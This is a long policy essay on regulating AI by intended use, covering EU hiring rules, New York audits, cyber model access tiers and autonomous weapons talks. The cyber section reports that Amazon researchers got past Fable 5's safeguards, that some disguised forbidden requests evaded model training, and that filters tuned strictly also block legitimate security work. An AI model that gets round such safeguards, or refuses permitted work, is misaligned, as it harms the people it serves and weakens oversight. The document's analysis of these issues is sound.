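Suppose a supermarket chain with 400 applications for a manager's job buys a tool that scores the CVs and shows the recruiter the top five. The recruiter is free to ignore them. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance still treats a tool like this as high-risk, because its scores are a primary basis for the decision and could rank women or disabled applicants lower. Software that only schedules interviews is not subject to the high-risk duties, and neither is a tool that helps applicants improve their own CVs.

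Under the Act, the company that sells the tool is its provider and has most of the duties. Before the sale, it must identify the risks and check the training data for bias. If the chain's past managers were mostly men who had never taken a career break, a model trained on their records may mark down anyone with a gap in employment, including many mothers. Checking for bias by ethnicity or disability can require personal data that European law normally restricts. The Act lets the provider use such data if nothing else will work, but the provider must protect the data and delete them afterwards.

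The provider must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and tell customers how accurate the tool is. It has to design the tool so that a person can understand a ranking and reject it. It then declares that the tool complies, attaches the CE mark found on other European products, and registers the tool in an EU database. No outsider has to approve the tool first, because biometric systems are the only listed use that can require an independent assessor. A careless provider could therefore declare a non-compliant tool compliant, and the authorities would have to discover the problem later.

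The supermarket, as the user or "deployer", has fewer duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the instructions, put a competent person with authority in charge of oversight, and make sure the data it feeds in are relevant. It must keep the logs for at least six months and tell workers' representatives and applicants about the tool. If it has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities.

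Human oversight is the weakest of these protections. A recruiter who has bought a tool to avoid reading 400 CVs is unlikely to read the ones it ranked low, even though the Act warns of "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine's answer too readily. The logs are more useful, since an investigator can use them to compare how the tool scored different groups of applicants.

A recruiter could also skip the specialised tool and paste the CVs into a general chatbot. If the supermarket uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose, the Act can treat the supermarket as the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers mustn't turn its system into a high-risk one. Many small employers won't know these rules, and an inspector has no easy way to see what a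 recruiter typed.

### Why the Act has a chapter on models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and based its risk tiers on a product's intended purpose. But a language model has many uses, such as ranking job applicants, writing poems and correcting code. Classifying it as high-risk because someone might use it for hiring would impose the same regulatory burden on using it to write poems. Leaving the model unregulated would make small software companies that build on it responsible for faults in a system whose training data they had never seen.

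Lawmakers responded with separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models. All developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also write technical documentation and give information to the businesses that build on their models. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test for dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

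Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* explains that a model legally poses systemic risk if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or has a comparable effect on the market through its reach. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A training run of that size costs about $14 million at the chip price assumed earlier, which many companies far behind the frontier can afford. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate smaller models. The definition leaves out models used only for research before release, as *Recital 97* explains.

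The hiring tool shows why rules on use need this chapter. If its provider builds it on another company's language model, the provider can't examine the training data for bias or explain the model's errors without the developer's help. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get, and the rule on use works only if the developer meets its duty.

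### What the EU has postponed and what it can enforce

The July amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed high-risk uses would have begun. It delayed those duties by 16 months and the duties for regulated products by 12 months. The stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time, which would have made compliance much more expensive. The law firm COBALT gives the same explanation in *digital omnibus on ai*.

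The delay will last longer for some products. A provider that sells a ranking tool before 2 December 2027 can generally keep selling it afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Hiring software changes often, so most providers will probably lose this exemption in time. But the exemption rewards companies for keeping old models on sale, when a safety rule should discourage that.

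The Omnibus also weakened a duty to train staff. Companies originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that employees who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they only have to take steps to support that understanding.

In other respects the Omnibus strengthened enforcement. It made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest platforms and search engines. The office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. If Google built a recruitment assistant on its Gemini model, the office could supervise both the assistant and the model. The EU began by regulating products by use and is now moving part of that work to the body that supervises developers.

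Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the chapter on general-purpose models. It can request documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model, and impose fines. No fine or order under these powers appears to have become public by early December, but four months is too short to conclude much from that. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, 2024) rightly makes effective enforcement a condition of the AI Act's success, and that condition is still untested.

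### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants in advance.

The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool shortlists 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 21/30, or 0.7. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

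The ratio can't determine whether a tool is fair. Suppose the job requires a licence, which 30 of the men and 21 of the women hold, and the tool selects exactly those people. It makes no mistakes, yet its ratio is 0.7. To reach 0.8, it would have to shortlist three women without a licence or reject four men who have one. Whether that would be fairer depends partly on whether the job really needs the licence. Curl and Rozenshtein report that researchers have found at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. They also point out that the alternative to a biased tool may be a biased recruiter.

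The law's main failure is that outsiders often can't tell whether an employer is complying. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The paper's title refers to the difficulty of interpreting the missing documents. An employer without a report may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't apply to its tool. The city's rules cover only tools that largely determine the decision or can overrule a person's judgement.

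In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced its law on automated hiring tools. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

The problem is that the city depends on complaints, and applicants who never receive a notice don't know they have anything to complain about. Weak penalties don't explain it, because each day of unlawful use can bring a separate fine of up to $1,500, so a year could cost more than $500,000.

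The EU Act avoids some of these mistakes. It covers ranking tools even when recruiters can override them, and a provider that claims an exemption for a listed use must document its reasons and enter the system in the database. Regulators will therefore have a list of companies to question, which New York's regulators never had, though the list will omit any company that ignores the Act altogether.

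### Credit and medicine

Lending shows how regulating a use can reveal who has been harmed by it. Since the 1970s, US federal law has required lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons on request, whether a clerk or a computer made the decision. Applicants know which lender rejected them and can challenge a reason that is false or suspicious.

States can also investigate patterns that no single borrower could see. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. She alleged that it had failed to test its AI underwriting for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. The company agreed to change how it governs its models. She relied on consumer-protection and fair-lending laws, which supports the claim that existing laws can apply to AI. One settlement doesn't show how common the problem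 is among other lenders.

Medicine is further along because device manufacturers already needed permission before AI arrived. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device for a stated use, such as flagging possible strokes on brain scans, and the manufacturer has to provide evidence about that use. It has authorised more than 1,000 devices that contain AI. The approach suits these devices because experts can check the software's answer against the patient's actual condition.

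Regulation based on intended use works poorly for general chatbots. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends, and a company can say that its assistant isn't for diagnosis while millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness because it defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's own instructions, advertising and documents.

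### Human-like services in China

China's rules on AI services that imitate human personality and form emotional bonds with users took effect on 15 July 2026, less than seven months after the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft. The draft required companies to remind users that they were talking to a machine, and to prompt them to take a break after two hours. It also required a member of staff to take over a conversation if a user spoke of suicide, and a security assessment for services with more than a million registered users.

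The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba were about to disable custom human-like agents before the rules took effect. Large companies therefore changed their products before the first penalty. This is better evidence of compliance than there is from New York, but it doesn't show that users are safer. Adults who used the agents harmlessly lost them too, and some may have moved to less careful services.

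The Chinese government imposed these rules during its rivalry with the United States. It could do so with little disadvantage because companion chatbots contribute little to military power and foreign services have limited access to the Chinese market. The case fits the earlier argument that a rule lasts under competition when breaking it brings little gain and when the state can punish violators.

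### Competitiveness and delay

European companies resisted more successfully. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act's main duties for two years in the name of competitiveness. They got most of what they wanted on high-risk uses. The Omnibus cites "competitiveness and innovation" when it calls for standards that would make compliance simpler, though not as its reason for the new dates. The missing standards were a real problem, and they also gave governments a convenient reason to do what industry asked.

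American states have hesitated too. Colorado passed a law in May 2024 requiring reasonable care against discrimination by high-risk systems. Curl and Rozenshtein report that by March 2026 the state had delayed the law until at least June. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill.

These delays weaken Koonin's contrast between feasible rules on use and futile rules on development. Foreign sellers of hiring software will have to obey the Act too, but Europe still delayed the rules for fear of falling behind. The duties on developers of general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, and the Omnibus left them in place. They affect few companies, many of which had signed a voluntary code explaining how to comply, whereas the high-risk duties affect employers, banks and software firms across 27 countries. This comparison concerns developer duties, so it provides little evidence about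 whether Europe could sustain a cap on capability.

Supporters of use rules can fairly reply that a delay isn't a failure. National Law Review warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause. The original bans remained in force throughout, and lawmakers added new ones. A woman rejected by a ranking tool because of her sex can already sue under discrimination law, and a maker of diagnostic software still needs approval under medical device rules. Starting the high-risk duties without standards might have produced a lot of paperwork and little protection.

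The reply is persuasive for one postponement with fixed dates. By December 2027, governments will have had more than three years since the Act became law to appoint authorities and agree on standards, so the shortage of standards would be a much weaker excuse for postponing the duties again.

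## Cyber uses: the same skill defends and attacks

In cybersecurity, a defender and an attacker do the same work until almost the last step. Both search a program for flaws, and both may then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Defenders write exploits because software makers often ignore a report until someone demonstrates that the problem is real. The defender sends the exploit to the maker, who writes a correction called a patch, while the attacker runs it on somebody else's computer. An inspector can usually tell whether an employer's software ranks job applicants or only schedules their interviews, but defensive and offensive cyber uses rarely differ so clearly.

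Even a successful defence can help attackers for a while. Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and computers remain exposed until their owners install it. In March 2017, Microsoft issued a patch for the flaw that WannaCry exploited. Two months later, the attack still disrupted dozens of English hospital trusts.

### Consent and attribution

The main American law on computer crime, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, forbids people to enter a computer without authorisation. This is a use rule based on the owner's consent. A tester hired by a bank to break into its systems commits no crime, but a stranger who types the same commands does. In 2022 the Justice Department also told prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith.

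After an attack, a court can decide whether the server's owner had consented, but consent is little help in screening requests beforehand. A request for a way into a server looks the same whether or not the owner has agreed to a security test, and a criminal can claim to have a contract for one.

Prosecutors must then find out who the attacker was. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world and, by a White House estimate, caused about $10 billion in damage. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military eight months later. American prosecutors charged six Russian officers in October 2020, but Russia does not extradite its citizens, and none has stood trial. Criminal law works better against offenders in countries that cooperate. Even there, each case takes time to investigate, and AI could increase the number of cases much faster than governments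 can train investigators.

### Export controls on encryption

Governments have twice tried to control the tools of computer security instead of what people do with them. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, so it protects a bank transfer and a terrorist's messages equally well.

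Companies could generally export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, meaning 40 ones and zeros. That allows about 1.1 trillion possible keys. Each extra bit doubles the number, so a 128-bit key, which Americans could use within the United States, has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possibilities. The short keys let American intelligence agencies read foreign messages, but other people could break them too. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found a 40-bit key in eight days by trying possibilities on about 120 workstations.

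Strong encryption spread abroad anyway. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Investigators pursued him for three years before dropping the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which people could legally export and scan into a computer. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, and American companies complained that they were losing sales to these products. That year, a federal appeals panel ruled that publishing encryption code was protected speech, although the court later agreed to rehear the case.

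The Clinton administration relaxed export controls on encryption in stages. It moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department in 1996, and in January 2000 it let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review. By then online shops and banks needed strong encryption, so the controls were making their customers less secure.

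The controls delayed strong encryption in ordinary software for several years, which was part of their purpose. They also did unintended harm, because many programs kept the weak export mode long after the law changed. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could force some browsers and websites to fall back on it.

In one respect, frontier AI is easier to restrict than encryption software such as PGP, because the developer can keep a model's weights private, whereas anyone could run PGP on a home computer. Open-weight models are more like PGP because people can copy them just as freely.

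### Export controls on intrusion software

The second attempt came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries (41 at the time) that agree on lists of military and dual-use goods and control their export under national law. In December 2013 they added "intrusion software" to the lists because they were worried about companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team, which sold spying tools to governments that used them against journalists and dissidents.

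The definition covered software that evades detection or defeats a computer's protections to take data or change how a program runs. A ban on exporting the software itself could have applied to anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop, so the governments instead controlled the tools for creating and operating it and the technical knowledge needed to develop it.

Security researchers objected that this knowledge includes how a flaw works and how someone could exploit it, which a good flaw report explains. When the Commerce Department's BIS proposed an American version in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Under the proposal, a company might have needed a licence to send a report to an engineer abroad or show it to a foreign colleague in the same office. Google warned that it could need thousands of licences. That autumn, HP withdrew from a Tokyo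 contest that pays researchers for finding flaws and passes the details to the products' makers, because Japan's version of the controls was legally difficult to comply with.

BIS abandoned its proposal, and the United States went back to the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted the exchange of technical knowledge for vulnerability disclosure and for responding to attacks. They also narrowed the restriction on software to tools that command and control intrusion software. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the first agreement. Like criminal law, it uses a test of consent. Companies can make many cybersecurity exports without a licence unless they know or have reason to know that someone will use the product on a system without its owner's permission.

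The controls had some effect on the companies that prompted them. Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016. But export licensing protects dissidents only if the government issuing the licences wants to protect them. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists without being a member, approved foreign sales of NSO Group's Pegasus, spyware that researchers later found on journalists' phones.

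### How the companies decide who gets access

Unlike sellers of encryption and spyware, AI developers can keep a model on their own computers, check who is asking, and answer some requests but not others.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the company had no plans to release it generally. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

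On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model to the vetted partners as Mythos 5 and to the public as Fable 5. Fable 5 has automated filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic set the filters to also block ambiguous or probably harmless requests, such as some ordinary searches for software flaws, because stricter filters miss fewer attacks.

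Suppose a developer receives a million cybersecurity requests a day, of which 1,000 come from attackers. A filter that blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others will stop 990 harmful requests and 19,980 legitimate ones, so about 95% of the requests it blocks are legitimate. Checking customers' identities helps because the developer can then loosen the filter for people it has reason to trust.

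Since 6 October Anthropic has had three levels of access for vetted customers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences, and writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
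| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Individuals must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Companies that want Red Team Access must prove they do this kind of work, for instance with testers' professional certificates, and confirm they check their employees' backgrounds. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier with the US government. It forbids extortion and mass destruction of data in every tier and generally keeps records of customers' requests to look for misuse.

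OpenAI also relies on vetting. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes the two tiers of OpenAI's Daybreak programme, Blue and Red, and how often each model answered requests for advanced cybersecurity work in tests. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%, the Blue version 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only in the Red tier, 95%. The Blue version is Sol without its outer filters, so the small difference suggests that most refusals come from Sol's own training. Defenders who join the programme therefore get little extra help with this kind of work unless OpenAI admits them to the Red tier.

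OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The public version reviews code and writes patches but won't produce exploits to demonstrate a flaw, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers could use it for advanced work first, with the Blue tier to follow. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests disguised to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. About one in twelve of these requests still got past the model's own training, so OpenAI adds filters and monitoring, which it admits will sometimes stop legitimate work.

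The arrangement gives two companies a lot of power over everyone else's security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that the companies can make money from the models they restrict. A security firm that they reject may lose business to one they accept. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will need the most advanced tools, but its June expansion brought the number with access to only about 200. Large software makers were a sensible place to start because their patches protect millions of customers, but a small hospital with its own old software gains much less from those patches.

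### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use either model, even an Anthropic employee in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone.

Such an order is called an "is informed" letter because it privately informs a company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often uses these letters to stop sales of chips or chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, and calls this one's breadth unprecedented.

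Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Export regulations also let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. But the order covered foreigners of every nationality. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which implies some legislators thought BIS lacked it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

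The government did not publish its reasons, but according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it was right, the order withheld a product worldwide to prevent something people could already do with competitors' models.

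The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupted harmless programming work more often than before. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards for testing. Meanwhile the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

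The government got a quick response because one company controlled every copy. But export law was badly suited to the danger because it distinguishes foreigners from Americans. On paper, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a German hospital's security team could not. Anthropic's identity checks would make it easier to comply with a narrower order for users in the vetted tiers, but not for the hundreds of millions of ordinary users who don't go through those checks.

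Anthropic objected mainly to the process. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory procedure. The company has since proposed a common scale for judging a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon report would have scored low on at least the first measure, what the bypass adds to existing tools. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* favours a period of evaluation followed by a staggered release, with an industry body doing the technical work under government supervision, as in American finance and electric power.

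### How long access rules can hold

An access rule stops working once an open-weight model can do the same job. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the two on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. Breaking one of these networks completely requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

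The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It matched an Anthropic model four months older on the short tasks and one almost seven months older on the simulated networks. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The seven-month figure is less certain because AISI tested fewer networks than tasks, and the networks had no active defenders. Safeguards hardly affected the results, and an attempt on the large network cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the Anthropic models.

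Counting 4 to 7 months from the announcement of Mythos Preview gives a date between early August and early November 2026. AISI warns against using its 4-to-7-month estimate this way, because Mythos Preview was one of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen and open-weight developers may take longer to match it. A joint test by AISI and its American counterpart supports the warning, since the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

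Defenders have less time than the lag between one model's release and another's, because they can start preparing only after the developer grants them access. If the lag for Mythos Preview were seven months, an organisation that first got a model of that class on 6 October would have had about one month to prepare.

Anthropic's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, and the company now considers the bottleneck to be checking, reporting and patching flaws rather than finding them. If software makers patched 1,000 of these a month, more than 6,000 would remain after four months and more than 3,000 after seven, and an attacker may need only one. Another engineer writing patches could then help defenders more than another month of restricted access.

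### Whether this is regulation of use or of development

Access rules don't limit what a developer may build, and by themselves they don't limit what an approved customer may do. Anthropic and OpenAI kept training more capable models while they restricted the existing ones. Anthropic's newest public and restricted models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are still one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. This arrangement does little for someone who fears the capability itself, because the developer still has the unrestricted version and a thief could steal it.

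Access rules make rules on use easier to enforce. A developer that knows its customers and keeps records of their requests can link an attack to an account much faster than the three years it took to charge anyone over NotPetya. It can also close the account before an attack succeeds. This works only if the attacker uses that developer's model under a traceable identity, and a criminal might steal an approved customer's login. Anthropic tries to prevent such theft by requiring stronger logins and no longer allowing permanent access keys.

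A government that wants such rules has to work through the developer. It can order a company to exclude certain customers, but only the company can run the checks, adjust the filters and read the logs. Koonin's proposal to regulate use and leave development free therefore has to include duties on the few companies that develop the models, because that is the most practical way to control use in cybersecurity. His opponents have to accept that cyber defenders need the more capable models too. A cap on development would have kept Mythos Preview from the partners who found those 10,000 flaws, though it might also have given them more time before attackers had anything comparable.

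## Military uses: autonomous weapons and human control

Most AI law doesn't cover the armed forces. The EU AI Act exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. Software that picks out people in drone footage is therefore exempt if only an army uses it, but the Act applies if the police use it too. Lawmakers wrote in a recital that international law is the better framework for regulating lethal force. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. But no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

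Koonin expects states to refuse limits on AI development, but he recommends an agreement on weapons that operate without meaningful human control. Governments have discussed such an agreement for more than a decade, and those talks provide some evidence of whether states accept limits on military use more readily than limits on development.

### What the Red Cross proposes

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without human intervention once someone has activated it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if a person chooses its target.

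The definition includes some old weapons. Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* quotes Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), on anti-personnel mines and on warship defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles. Sailors supervise these defences but have no time to approve each shot. Gisel considers the risk from them fairly limited because they operate at sea against missiles with a recognisable signature. He worries more about loitering munitions, which search for an enemy radar and dive onto it, because the radar may stand on infrastructure that civilians also use.

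The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable, as well as any that directly target people. It would restrict the rest, for instance by limiting where and for how long a weapon may search for targets. Gisel objects to weapons that target people partly because a weapon may not recognise that a soldier has surrendered or been wounded since it was activated. The ICRC's proposal goes further than a use rule because it also covers development.

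### The Geneva conference

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Its Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be binding. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had supported a resolution calling for negotiations, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews.

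Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The United States preferred non-binding guidelines and proposed taking five years to draft them. According to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, Russia held up the first day by insisting that observers speak only at the end of the session, a demand no other state supported.

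The CCW works by consensus, so any one of these governments could block a decision. The conference eventually gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. The parties replaced the word "negotiate" with "develop" because some delegations had objected, the conference president said in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The result could be a binding protocol or a voluntary code, and the parties don't have to adopt either.

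That is still more than the previous review conference achieved in 2021, when the parties agreed only to ten days of talks to consider proposals (Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots*, 2021). By then, 40 countries had called for new law, and the United States, Russia, India and Israel led the resistance. Support has since grown a great deal, but mostly the same military powers still object.

According to Human Rights Watch, China was among the countries that wanted new law on autonomous weapons in 2021, but "on use only". Such a rule would let China keep developing and stockpiling these weapons as long as it didn't use them. Other countries would probably build their own to deter it, much as armies kept poison gas under the Geneva Protocol.

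Supporters could also leave the CCW and write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No single opponent could then block the treaty, but opponents could refuse to join. Russia, China and the United States never joined the landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from it in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. Members of a treaty on autonomous weapons would face similar pressure to withdraw if they had a well-armed neighbour outside it.

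The conference gives little reason to expect limits on use to succeed where limits on development fail. The American government rejects binding international rules on both, and accepting either would mean giving up a military advantage.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

On 19 November, while delegates were still meeting in Geneva, President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly as requiring a person to be involved before any "major military operation", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

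Requiring human control over military decisions is very different from requiring it only over major operations. A drone's attack on a single truck involves a military decision but is not a major operation. Under the narrower rule, a general could order an offensive and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets.

The agreement has no written text that could settle the question. VOA notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks, and the White House did not respond when Frudd's newspaper asked for details, so the public account of its terms comes from Bessent. The governments could evidently put a broad principle in writing when they wanted to, since Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written declaration that day that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports.

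The US and Chinese militaries also have reasons to want a loose rule. In September, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He warned that unless governments specify which decisions must remain human, commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

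An earlier understanding on nuclear weapons is firmer. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The agreement was not a treaty and did not provide for inspections. But it concerned a single decision that very few people can make, and neither leader had much to gain by handing that decision to software.

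The 2024 statement keeps a person in charge of the decision to launch but does not limit the use of AI in the warning systems that person relies on. If AI wrongly reports that missiles are on their way, a president may have only minutes to respond and would still make the decision, but based on false information.

### Why the ban on blinding lasers held

The CCW has produced one successful limit on use, its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. The protocol forbids armies to use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and forbids governments to transfer them to anyone, but it doesn't forbid research, manufacture or possession. The danger was real, since a Chinese company was offering a portable laser for sale that year and the US Defense Department was cancelling one that soldiers could mount on a rifle. No army is known to have used such lasers on a large scale.

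In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, examine this and many other cases. They argue that the success of arms control depends on whether states want a limit and can make it work. States decide whether they want one by weighing a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems. To work, the limit needs a clear line between what is allowed and what is banned, rules that armies can obey in war, some way to check compliance, and the cooperation of every state whose participation is essential.

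Armies gave up little under the laser ban, because soldiers may still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind an enemy temporarily, for much of the same effect. Scharre and Lamberth admit that it isn't obvious why being blinded by a laser is worse than being killed, but governments found the injury especially repugnant.

The next table applies their conditions to the two kinds of human control discussed above. The entries for AI are judgements, and governments may disagree with them.

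| Condition | Permanent blinding by laser | Autonomous choice of targets | Nuclear launch by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value of the banned act | Low, since dazzlers remain legal | High, especially where radio links fail | Low |
| Revulsion | Strong | Strong for attacks on people, weaker for attacks on missiles | Strong |
| Clear line | Fairly clear | Disputed | Clear for the launch order, unclear for advice |
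| Ease of obeying in war | Easy | Hard | Easy |
| Ease of checking | Moderate, because victims have recognisable injuries | Poor | Poor |
| States needed | Those with advanced lasers | Many, since drones are cheap | Nine |

The most serious problem with requiring a person to approve every strike may be that the rule would be hard to obey. Scharre and Lamberth mention the failed limits on submarines between the world wars. A treaty required a submarine to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. But submarines had no room for the crew, and a submarine that surfaced to help them could easily be sunk. Germany soon ignored the rule in the Second World War, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

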